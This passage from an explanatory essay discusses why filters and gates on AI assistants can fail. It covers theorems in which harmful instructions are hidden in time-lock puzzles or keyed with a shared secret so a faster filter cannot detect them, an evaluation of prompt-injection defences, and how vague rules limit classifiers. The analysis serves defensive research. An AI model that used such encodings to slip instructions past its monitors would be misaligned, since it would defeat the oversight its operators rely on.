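Other results concern filters that could succeed in principle but would take too long. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter with much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

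The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary a lot, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model and cannot see inside it. The speed assumption is realistic because filters usually work under tight limits on time and computing, as *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes. But the theorem shows only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct is contrived. In a variant, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, which defeats even filters that take longer to run, as long as they cannot break standard cryptography.

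The result on output filters depends on a stranger assumption, that harm is defined by a measure neither the model nor the filter can access. Under that assumption, the proof constructs a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from another model's answers. The assumption might fit a business plan whose damage appears years later, but it does not fit an email with the payroll file attached, which code can recognise.

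Output filters can work very well when the forbidden content can be listed in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that checked for known secret values allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. Such a filter would protect a password but not the news in the warehouse memo.

### Rules without an agreed meaning

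All of these theorems assume a rule that gives every case a right answer, but whether something is "harmful" or "what the user wanted" doesn't always have one. Yin similarly distinguishes confining an agent to listed actions, which code can check, from judging whether an action is dangerous, which has no complete definition.

No classifier can be perfectly accurate if it is judged against people who disagree with each other. Suppose two managers label the same files as confidential or not and disagree on 5% of them. Any yes-or-no classifier must contradict one manager on each disputed file, so its average disagreement with the two is at least 2.5%. A better model cannot lower that minimum, but the managers can lower it by agreeing on what "confidential" means.

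The user may not have decided what they want either. The employee asked the assistant to send the haulage firm "whatever it needs" to quote for the move. The alarm codes might help the firm plan an early start, and the employee may never have considered whether to share them. A more capable model might guess well or ask when it should, but a gate would have no stored fact to check the guess against.

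The company could replace the vague word with a definition that code can apply, such as "every file in the personnel, legal and board folders, and every file its author has marked". A gate can enforce this exactly. But if the author saved the warehouse memo in the logistics folder without marking it, the gate will send it, and the mistake will be in the definition instead of the classifier. Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much can be dangerous, because a withheld document may contain a warning. If the safety notice about the loading bay is in the legal folder, a gate that enforces the company's definition perfectly will withhold it from the haulage firm.
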